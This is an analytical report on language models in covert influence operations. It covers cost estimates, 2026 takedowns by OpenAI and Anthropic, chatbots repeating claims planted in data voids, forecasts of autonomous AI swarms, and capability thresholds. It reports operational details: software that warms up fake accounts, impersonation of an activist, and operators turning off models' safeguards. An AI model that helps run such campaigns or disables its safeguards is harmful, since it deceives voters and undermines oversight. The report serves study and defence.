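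Some propagandists only want a post to look popular and don't need original writing. A 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical post, or five cents each. That is half the cost of reviewing one machine-written draft in the example. These propagandists could buy cheap comments instead of using a language model, so the model saves them much less than a comparison with paid writers suggests.

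Real supporters can provide accounts for free. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a central system writes a different message for each supporter to post from their own account. Because the supporters are volunteers, the operator doesn't pay w/Lr for any messages they review. The operator still has to recruit them, and they may refuse to post a message they dislike.

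Reaching an audience can cost far more than writing messages or obtaining accounts. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude chatbots with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for immigrants' access to cheaper college tuition, and with real campaign advertisements on three issues. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning.

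In the tuition experiment, both methods raised support by about 13 percentage points, so it took roughly eight conversations to win one extra supporter. Even at ten cents per conversation, the model would account for less than a dollar of the $48. Almost all the rest must be the cost of getting people to talk to it. Chen and colleagues also found ordinary campaigning much easier to expand, and concluded that chatbots did not yet have substantially greater potential for mass persuasion. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the more persuasive models of 2026 would need fewer conversations per supporter. A covert operation's costs could also be quite different from those of a campaign that can advertise openly.

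Finally, the calculation assumes that every usable post is worth having. An operator who pays $1.00 per post should write only those worth at least $1.00 to the campaign. When the cost falls to 41 cents, posts worth 50 or 60 cents become worthwhile too, so the extra posts are less valuable than the earlier ones. A tenfold increase in output would then increase influence by much less than tenfold, unless the aim is to bury other people's posts. A post that nobody reads does nothing for the campaign, so writing it with a model only reduces the loss from $1.00 to 41 cents.

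## What known influence operations show about the assessments

By 2023, tests of GPT-3 suggested that propagandists had good reason to use language models. That March, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out for the Knight First Amendment Institute that hardly any seemed to be doing so. Someone had just leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to researchers who applied, and many experts expected the leak to lead to a wave of scams and disinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that slightly weaker models had been free to download for years, and that they knew of no documented malicious use except one research study.

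They thought it unlikely that misuse was happening unreported, because so much careless or lazy use had come to light, such as students cheating on homework and bots flooding a science-fiction magazine with submissions. This comparison is weaker than it looks because covert operators try hard to avoid detection, whereas an editor flooded with bad stories notices and complains.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued, following the philosopher Seth Lazar, that influence operations are limited by distribution rather than by the cost of producing lies. They suspected that spam works the same way, since a spammer's main problem is finding the few people who will fall for a scam. Some spammers write unconvincing messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply and they waste no time on anyone else. A chatbot that handles the replies would weaken this reason for writing badly. Kapoor and Narayanan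 themselves thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models.

They accepted that they could be wrong and proposed a test. If no reports of malicious use had appeared a few months after the leak, people should rethink the risk. Reports did appear, mostly from 2024 onwards, so the claim that nobody was misusing language models soon went out of date, though the argument about distribution has held up much better.

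### The record since 2024

In May 2024, OpenAI exposed five influence operations in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), none of which had found a substantial audience. Ben Nimmo, who had by then joined OpenAI, said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024) that every operation had mixed human and AI content, and that the models helped with volume and translation but not with reaching an audience. After OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation that August, the analyst Max Lesser of the think tank FDD (2024) predicted that nearly every foreign influence operation aimed at the United States would use AI, but that AI would not necessarily make them better.

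The prediction about use has more or less come true. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), Meta now finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts. Meta estimated that the Iran-linked campaign had "moderate" reach, more than most state-backed campaigns get.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate the reach of influence operations on Nimmo's Breakout Scale. Category One operations stay within one community on one platform. Category Two operations either post on several platforms without reaching people outside their own network, or reach outsiders on only one platform. Category Three operations post on several platforms and show signs of reaching real audiences there. An operation is in Category Four when established news outlets carry its content, and in Category Five when a celebrity or politician takes up the story. Category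 Six operations lead to a policy change or other concrete action, or call for violence.

The table lists eleven operations that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, in order of reach. Anthropic described seven of them in its September report. The other four come from three OpenAI reports: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the ratings for the October cases.

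| Operation | What the model did | Size of the operation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts (Anthropic) | Wrote tweets that looked like ordinary citizens' opinions | Batches of 50 | One |
| "Tech and Tariffs", China (OpenAI) | Wrote comments and drew cartoons about US technology policy | Large batches | One |
| LKM, France (Anthropic) | Wrote and rewrote articles for fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles | Two |
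| Malaysian election platform (Anthropic) | Built software to run fake accounts and target voters | About 1,000 accounts | Two |
| Exiled Iranian opposition (Anthropic) | Impersonated an activist in private conversations | Copied his style from about 8,400 posts | Two |
| Fake news in rural Bangladesh (Anthropic) | Invented stories, headlines and prompts for images | At least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines | Three |
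| Campaign for the United Arab Emirates (Anthropic) | Ghost-wrote human-rights reports and UN testimony | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
| International Burke Institute, Russia (OpenAI) | Wrote posts promoting a fake think tank | Posts on five platforms | Low Three |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Daily broadcasts | Four |
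| "Bogus Bylines", Iran (OpenAI) | Polished articles and wrote pitches to editors; wrote comments | Almost 100 articles | Four for articles, Two for comments |
| "Dark Clark", Russia (OpenAI) | Mostly wrote internal reports | Little campaign content | Five |

Operations that published more did not reach further. LKM's 8,913 articles stayed in Category Two, while about 100 Iranian articles reached Category Four. This may be partly because Anthropic removed LKM's account before the network had built an audience.

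The ratings are also rough. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because they appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they spread beyond the audiences of the channels that showed them. That seems closer to Category Two, where it placed the Malaysian platform. The categories don't measure audience size, so one politician's reaction can lift an operation to Category Five even if far fewer people saw it than saw a Category Three operation.

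### Fake accounts and real newsrooms

The "Bogus Bylines" operation is an unusually direct test of the distribution argument because its operators used the same model for two kinds of distribution. They invented seven journalists, had ChatGPT polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that roughly a dozen outlets published or republished the articles, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. The difference in reach must therefore come mostly from the outlets.

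But better writing may have helped the operators get into those outlets. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Clemson University online influence researcher Darren Linvill said AI had made the articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan treated writing and distribution as separate problems, but they were linked in this case because editors judge the writing before deciding whether to publish it. An operator who lacks fluent English can therefore gain distribution by improving the prose.

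The Iranian operation's gain from using ChatGPT is hard to measure. One of the outlets was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without review. The Middle East Monitor is better evidence of a gain, because it published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. But Brandt recalls for the Council on Foreign Relations that Russia placed articles by a false persona in several independent news sites as early as 2016. No language model could have written them then. ChatGPT probably gave the Iranians an ability that better-staffed operations already had.

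"Dark Clark" reached further than "Bogus Bylines" and depended less on ChatGPT, which its operators used mainly to write reports to their superiors. According to those reports, in May 2026 the operators sent emails that appeared to come from an education authority in Lima, telling schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland.

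That reaction explains the Category Five rating, the highest OpenAI has given. Anyone with a plausible email address and some knowledge of Polish history could have done the same without a model. OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, though in this case news reports confirm parts of the story.

The operators of "Dark Clark" also ran a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of the center's published work was original research by these employees. This is surprising, because using a model would probably have been cheaper and would have avoided the risk of employees becoming suspicious. Perhaps the operators wanted people who could interview experts and give the front a real presence.

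OpenAI checked 36 articles on the International Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of them credited to the wrong author. The operators used ChatGPT only to promote the site. Neither the tests of GPT-3 nor the cost models accounted for the possibility that a propagandist who wants to appear scholarly can copy real scholarship for free.

OpenAI has now exposed 30 covert influence operations, and concludes in Bot Mutiny that those which placed content in real media tended to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. Part of this is true by definition if reach means a Breakout category, since an operation enters Category Four by appearing in established media. But the follower counts of the outlets in "Bogus Bylines", the weak response to the comments, and the reach of the state broadcasters in Anthropic's report suggest the same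 without relying on the scale.

Iran's AI-made Lego videos are one exception. Lesser, who had been doubtful about quality in 2024, told RFE/RL that they were probably among the most successful Iranian propaganda he had seen aimed at foreigners. The videos spread because people share funny videos on their own. It is less clear that text can spread this way.

In October 2026, DiResta assessed that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument implies that the extra quantity matters little as long as distribution is the constraint. OpenAI lent their argument some support when it said its October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced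 Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* likewise finds that AI improved Iran's tactics without changing its basic strategy.

Both positions leave the effect on opinion unproven, and they differ mainly over how much quality matters. For posts by unknown accounts, the evidence favours the sceptics, since thousands of fluent posts have gone unread. For articles that have to get past an editor, DiResta's point about quality seems right, though the evidence so far comes mostly from one Iranian operation.

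### Uses that the early tests left out

The assessments of GPT-2 and GPT-3 covered text written for an audience, but not the possibility that a model might build the software used to run an operation. In the Malaysian case, a Turkish technology company used Claude to build dashboards for running its fake accounts and a system for targeting voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The software gave each new account a warm-up period to make it look real. It also had a setting for how many artificial views a politician's posts would get, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account.

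A model that writes software can therefore help distribute content as well as write it, which Kapoor and Narayanan's argument did not anticipate. So far, such models have helped more with imitating an audience than with reaching a real one. The dashboards recorded figures in the millions for one official, but Anthropic could not verify them and found no evidence that the platform's content had reached authentic communities.

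Some forecasts about methods were right. CSET thought GPT-3 needed a human partner, and most operations still have one, but the Bangladeshi operation ran with very little supervision. One man rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time. Other software turned the results into videos and queued them on YouTube. Goldstein and colleagues expected investigators to rely less on wording, and Anthropic detected coordination among LKM's sites when they published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

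Wording still exposes some operators. An article on the Burke Institute's site referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, but a German or English writer would be unlikely to use the Russian word. OpenAI concluded that the article was written in a Slavic language and machine-translated. The operators had access to a model that would not have made this mistake, but they evidently didn't use it for everything.

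One influence operation has also used private conversation, which Goldstein and colleagues had listed as a new tactic. Members of a network that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, cloned an activist's Telegram account. They used Claude to imitate his style, based on his posts, and to discuss politics with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows did not know AI was involved. The network also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once and kept profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories.

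This operation is in Category Two, like LKM's, which shows how poorly the Breakout Scale fits operations that rely on trust. Messages to thirty people who believe they are hearing from a friend may matter more than several thousand unread articles, particularly if acting on a false message could get the recipients arrested. Nobody has reported what these contacts believed or did afterwards.

### Chatbots that repeat planted claims

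In all these cases the propagandist used the model directly. The 2026 US midterm elections drew attention to a different method, in which the propagandist publishes a claim and other people's chatbots repeat it.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked operation that had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in the previous election. It got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the accusation.

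Brandt attributes this to a data void, a topic on which little reliable information exists. Many chatbots search the web before they answer. When a false claim is a few hours old, no newspaper has yet rebutted it, so the search may find only the claim. Search engines had the same weakness in the previous decade, but they showed a list of links, whereas a chatbot gives an answer. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots.

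It is also unclear how many more people the accusation reached through chatbots. Gemini could repeat it only to people who asked about Talarico, and most of them had probably heard it already. For them, the chatbot's answer would have served more as confirmation than as news. That could still be useful to a propagandist, because people are usually told to check rumours.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) measured the problem more systematically by finding topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered, then asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye; GDI says it had not. GDI analysed 128 answers from each model on contested or false claims.

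| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

Repeating a claim is not always harmful. For example, Claude attributed the capture of Volnoye to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all answers that presented a claim as true, about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. Answers also varied between attempts. When asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral sometimes stated the capture as fact and sometimes said there was no evidence for it, so asking each question only once could easily miss the problem.

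These rates apply to questions that GDI chose because reliable coverage was missing. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) audited better-known pro-Kremlin falsehoods and found that Claude repeated them 15% of the time when asked as a typical user would ask. In seven earlier audits, Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources on 4% of similar prompts. Newer models evidently don't become steadily more resistant.

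GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block, and for only one with it. The number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, but the test was too small to detect a modest improvement. Even so, blocking the original source may come too late once other websites have copied a claim.

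Early assessments of text generation did not measure this route to harm. The propagandist needs no account with an AI company, so closing accounts doesn't help, and how persuasively the model can write makes no difference. The risk depends on how the model searches and how well it judges sources, which depend on the product built around the model as much as on the model itself. A company could immediately create the problem by adding web search to a model that had passed every test of persuasion.

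### Operations missing from the record

Nearly all the evidence about how propagandists use models comes from the companies that sell them. Each company sees only its own customers, and operators switch between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a link between an operation that Anthropic had exposed and an actor that OpenAI had removed the year before. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back after a ban and used other companies' tools to make videos. Both the radio operation in the Central African Republic and "Dark Clark" may belong to Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence business. If so, one organisation was using Claude for its work in Africa and ChatGPT for its work in Latin America, and each company saw only part of its activity.

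No company sees what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. In June, OpenAI noted that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally, and could not say why the operators it had caught used ChatGPT instead. Evidence about operations that use local models has to come from other sources. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), for example, relies on leaked documents for its account of GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to have used generative AI for influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The record of known operations therefore provides the least evidence on the part of Kapoor and Narayanan's question that concerns the LLaMA leak, which prompted their article.

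Companies may also catch the less competent operators more often. Linvill thought the "Dark Clark" operators were caught partly because they used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses. As an invented example, suppose there are 80 careless operations, 5% of which reach a real audience, and 20 careful ones, 40% of which do. Twelve of the 100 succeed. If companies catch half of the careless operations but only a tenth of the careful ones, their reports will cover 42 operations, about three of them successful. The reports would show a success rate of 7% when the true rate is 12%. The bias could also run the other way, because an operation that reaches the news attracts investigators.

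The companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic picks notable and new ones. OpenAI's June report covered Chinese operators who criticised American data centres and tariffs, and a related network that spread false claims about ChatGPT's security. OpenAI depends on data centres and was itself a target. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) observed that the report echoed what others in the technology industry had been saying. That doesn't make the findings wrong. But OpenAI reported that the campaigns drew little engagement, and an operation with so little engagement might not have got a report if it had been about another subject.

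In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan asked AI companies to publish audits of how people misuse their models, and asked platforms to report how common machine-written misinformation is. Case studies can't replace these audits or reports. If a company published the number of influence operations it removed each quarter and rated the reach of each one, outsiders could at least see whether the share that succeeded was growing as its models improved.

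## Forecasting the misuse potential of models not yet built

Even a complete record of past operations would cover only models that people have already used. To decide which defences to start on, a developer needs some idea of what a propagandist could do with a model that will exist in two or three years. Researchers have tried to forecast this by extending trends, listing what models still can't do, getting current models to perform like more capable ones, and asking experts.

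### Trends and missing abilities

A forecaster can extend a trend by fitting a curve to several models' scores on the same test, against time, size or computing power, and using it to estimate a future model's score. This works best for quantities that engineers measure constantly. Goldstein and colleagues cited a finding that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a given standard had halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. If the cost of language models fell at that rate, a model as good as GPT-3 would have cost a quarter as much by January 2023, 32 months after GPT-3 came out. They reported research that had cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 10.

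Extrapolating from smaller models fails when a score nears its limit. Solaiman and colleagues trained a simple program to tell GPT-2's text from human text. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. A straight line through those two results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts 47% for GPT-3, worse than guessing. A stronger detector was right about 95% of the time on the largest GPT-2, so the trend mostly reflected the weakness of the first detector.

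A trend measured in English is also a poor guide to languages in which models perform worse. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that in many African languages, a shortage of data limits models but also weakens moderation and fact-checking. A model's low score in a language therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its speakers are safer.

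A forecaster can instead ask what stops propagandists from using current models, and watch for those obstacles to disappear. This produces a list of warning signs, usually without dates. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues worried that somebody would build an easy-to-use public service for producing text at scale, because simple tools had already let unskilled people make deepfakes. They called this a substantial threat and said it was hard to predict when it would arrive.

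A list of abilities can leave out relevant ones, as with the software that Claude built for the Malaysian operation. A model may also have a listed ability before anyone notices it. Goldstein and colleagues recalled that in 2017 few people expected the language models of 2022 to add and multiply three-digit numbers without being trained to do so, and warned that it can be hard to tell what even a current model can do.

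### Stand-ins and expert judgement

Researchers can use elicitation to estimate what a future model will be able to do, because fine-tuning, software or human help may give a current model abilities that the next one will have on its own. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist material, then compared the most distinctive words in each version's output and checked how clearly the texts separated by ideology. They found that GPT-2 picked up the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly.

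Researchers can also approximate a better model by having a person select a current model's best outputs. Kreps and McCain's hand-picked stories were roughly what a model would produce if its ordinary story were as good as GPT-2's best 15%. They previewed GPT-3's output fairly well, and GPT-3 didn't need a person to select its stories, but the experiment didn't show how soon such a model would come.

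Elicitation usually gives a lower bound on a model's capability, because testers stop when they run out of time or ideas, and further training can still make the model much more persuasive. But it can also overestimate what the next model will do on its own if an editor fixes the current model's political mistakes, because the next model may lack the editor's judgement.

In October 2021, Goldstein and colleagues held a two-day workshop where 30 specialists in AI, influence operations and policy discussed a paper sent to them beforehand. The researchers drew on the workshop for their published report but didn't present it as a consensus, and they gave no probabilities. They had high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but described their more detailed projections as plausible futures, not explicit forecasts.

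Forecasts need probabilities and dates so that people can later tell which experts forecast well. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2028, OpenAI or Anthropic will report an operation in Category Four or above that published content without human review. An expert who says 80% gets a Brier score (the squared error) of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over many questions, a lower average shows better judgement. But few such questions ever get a clear answer, and the answer depends on what companies choose to publish.

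### Scoring the forecasts of 2019 and 2023

In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues named four trends to watch. In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues listed unknowns and how each might change. The table includes those possible changes as forecasts.

| Year | Expected or possible change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Models run on personal devices | Happened |
| 2019 | More control over output | Happened: LKM set exact formats and character limits |
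| 2019 | More risk analysis | Partly: many more tests, no agreed way to compare two models |
| 2019 | Easier tools | Happened |
| 2023 | Usability: models follow instructions | Happened |
| 2023 | Reliability: fewer obvious errors, fresher information | Mostly: coherent at length, still wrong about facts |
| 2023 | Efficiency: lower costs | Happened: GPT-6 Luna costs under a hundredth of GPT-4's 2023 price |
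| 2023 | New abilities, such as long persuasive dialogue | Happened |
| 2023 | Models trained specially for influence | Shown in experiments; little public evidence of use |
| 2023 | Investment by states and marketing firms | Mostly happened |
| 2023 | A free, easy tool for the best models | Happened before publication |
| 2023 | Norms against using models for propaganda | Some AI companies ban it; no effective norm among states |

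The forecast about devices got the technology right. The evidence in 2019 was that Hugging Face had run the smallest GPT-2 model on iPhones. By 2026, much better models ran on ordinary computers and could write short political posts in character. But Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that the use of these models in coordinated real-world campaigns is still untested, so it is unclear how much this trend matters for propaganda.

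Solaiman and colleagues thought better interfaces would help less skilled attackers and narrow the gap between them and skilled ones. Ease of use mattered more than they emphasised, and to a wider group. Drozdiak reports that Russia, China and Iran have also been using ordinary products such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large campaigns easily. If states gain from the same tools as amateurs, the gap may not have narrowed much.

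The item on access shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. Goldstein and colleagues wrote that in 2022 there was no free online tool for producing state-of-the-art text at scale, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT, free to use, several weeks before their report came out.

Goldstein and colleagues expected that models with knowledge of recent events would help propagandists influence breaking news. Web search gave chatbots that knowledge, but it also led Google's and Microsoft's assistants to repeat the fake accusation against Talarico, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Goldstein and colleagues had warned that propagandists might manipulate legitimate chatbots, and gave as examples Microsoft's Tay, which users taught to post abuse, and tampering with a model's training. With web search, propagandists can manipulate a chatbot without using either method, by planting a story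 online for it to find the next morning.

Solaiman and colleagues knew in 2019 that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reports that the United States wanted to acquire machine-learning technology for overseas propaganda campaigns, which also suggests that a norm against such use is not emerging. Marketing firms have become involved too. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, describes a fake American think tank created by a firm working for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 reports in little over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

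These forecasts mostly got the direction of change right, especially on the technical items. That is less impressive than it looks, because some could hardly have failed; nobody in 2019 expected language models to become harder to use. The forecasts were also nearly useless for timing. A developer who read Goldstein and colleagues in January 2023 could not have worked out whether to prepare for campaigns run by AI in 2024 or in 2034.

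### How gradual improvement can change use suddenly

Timing matters because a propagandist's choices are often all-or-nothing, even when models improve smoothly. One such choice is whether to pay someone to read every post. An improvement of half a percentage point could make errors rare enough for the propagandist to drop the reader, and the same budget may then buy fifty times as many posts, as in the earlier cost example.

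Long tasks produce a similar jump. Suppose a campaign takes 50 steps, such as opening an account, passing a verification check and answering a reply, and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step with probability p completes the campaign with probability p^50.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole campaign |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

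Raising a model's success rate per step from 95% to 99% looks like a modest gain to a tester who scores single steps, but in a 50-step campaign it turns a model that nearly always fails into one that usually works. Real campaigns are more forgiving, since losing one account rarely ends them and a model can try again. If the model catches and repairs half its mistakes, 95% per step works like 97.5%, and it completes 28% of campaigns instead of 8%, so the jump in campaign success comes earlier, at a lower success rate per step.

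Use can also change suddenly while the underlying ability stays the same. Propagandists once had to run an image model themselves to invent a face for a fake profile. Then websites began offering generated faces to anyone, and the faces became common in influence operations. Goldstein and colleagues thought it quite possible that, without such an easy tool, operations would not have adopted them, or not as widely. A forecaster who tracked only image quality would have missed this increase in use.

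The change may still be gradual across operators as a whole, because some can tolerate more errors than others. It would be abrupt only if many of them had similar tolerances, or if one company sold them the whole process as a package.

### Malicious AI swarms

The most prominent forecast of an abrupt change concerns AI agents, models that can operate software and carry out tasks by themselves. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes swarms as groups of agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, and adapt as people respond. These swarms need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The researchers aim to separate documented trends from projections, and the strength of the evidence for their claims varies widely.

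| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Models can increase propaganda output without losing credibility | Demonstrated in a study of a real state-backed campaign |
| Models can shift deep-seated beliefs | Demonstrated in laboratory experiments |
| Pro-Kremlin sites publish material meant for AI training data | Inferred from articles duplicated across hundreds of domains with few human visitors |
| One operator could run thousands of AI personas | Projected from research on groups of agents |
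| Swarms could run millions of small tests and spread the best wording | Projected |
| Swarms could create false consensus, drive critics out of public life or make people accept postponed elections | Conditional on how platforms, media and politicians respond |

The claim about millions of tests seems the weakest, because however fast agents write variants, each test still needs people to read them. An operator needs about 160,000 views of each version to tell reliably whether a new wording raises the response rate from 1% to 1.1%. A million such tests would take more than 300 billion views.

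A similar doubt applies to the article's historical comparison. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues use this to illustrate the limits of human operators, which AI could help overcome. But it isn't clear that more labour would have reached the other 99% of users. They answer that agents could map social networks and win followers in chosen communities, but no one has yet demonstrated this on real people.

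Some of the projected methods appeared within about 15 months of the preprint. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and Israeli groups had built agents from downloadable Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages. The campaigns were crude, and in most cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards.

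The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of the investigation, gives figures for one of them. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, ran about 1,000 fake accounts that posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. Its co-founder called this defensive research and said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 were operational. IntelEye evidently had no trouble producing text, but most of its accounts didn't work and its agents' comments got little response.

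A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. This is compatible with the New York Times report, because they set a demanding standard. They describe a ladder of four levels:

1. People use AI to help write content.
2. People direct a set of coordinated AI personas.
3. Agents adapt their messages and targets to the response, with less supervision.
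4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks.

The agents in the New York Times report did more of the work than the second level requires, but these accounts contain no evidence that they changed tactics in response to readers. Meta has described automated systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention", so the third level may be close. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues treat the fourth level as speculative and expect teams of people and AI to come first. In these teams, people would supply local knowledge, working accounts and credibility. Most of the operations exposed in 2026 fit that description.

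### Faster progress makes forecasts late

At least one leading developer now appears to be improving its models faster than before. Forecasts based on past release intervals would miss this, because they assume that the next year will bring about as much improvement as the last. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's general capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

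Suppose a model able to run a whole campaign would be 24 months away at the old rate of progress. At 1.9 times that rate, it would be less than 13 months away, or between about 9 and 16 months across METR's interval. A mitigation that takes 18 months to develop would then be ready more than five months after the model instead of six months before it. If the company releases a model every six months, each release now brings nearly as much improvement as a year used to, so a safety margin designed to cover one release at the old rate now covers only about half of one.

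The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. At 1.4, the 24 months become 17. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If AI development does accelerate further, even 13 months could be too long. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check any of this.

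METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, which make up only some of a propagandist's work. Opening an account or building a dashboard either succeeds or fails, so models will probably improve at these tasks at roughly the faster rate. It is much harder to measure whether a message changed anyone's mind, and among commercial models persuasiveness had no clear relation to the computation used in initial training. Forecasts of automated campaigns therefore need to move earlier by more than forecasts of persuasion do.

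Even judgements about current models can lag behind the models' abilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Forecasters can reduce this lag by stating how much more progress an ability requires, for example two years' worth at the 2025 rate, and recalculating the date whenever someone measures the rate again.

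## How developers and regulators set thresholds

Knowing roughly when a dangerous model might arrive helps a developer only if it has a plan for that model. Since 2023, several AI companies have published such plans, which state how capable a model can become before the company must add safeguards or hold it back. The plans are fairly specific about biological weapons and hacking but vague about influence operations. OpenAI dropped its four-level scale for persuasion in 2025.

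### The parts of a threshold

A developer setting a threshold has to start from a harm, such as a foreign government using chatbots to swing a close election. It works out which ability a model would need for this, such as changing undecided voters' minds in a ten-minute conversation, and finds a test for that ability. Then it chooses the score that counts as dangerous, a lower score as a warning, and what it will do when a model reaches either.

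Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated on 17 April, follows roughly this order. Its "critical capability levels" describe the minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. Google sets an alert threshold below each level, which should trigger an alert if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. Staff then judge how close the model is to the level and plan a response.

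The faster models improve, the further the warning level should be below the danger level. Suppose a company treats an average opinion change of 15 points as dangerous, its models gain 0.25 points a month, and it runs the full test every six months. A model that scores just under the warning level today could score 1.5 points higher at the next test, so the warning level has to be 13.5 or lower. If models improve twice as fast, it has to be 12 or lower.

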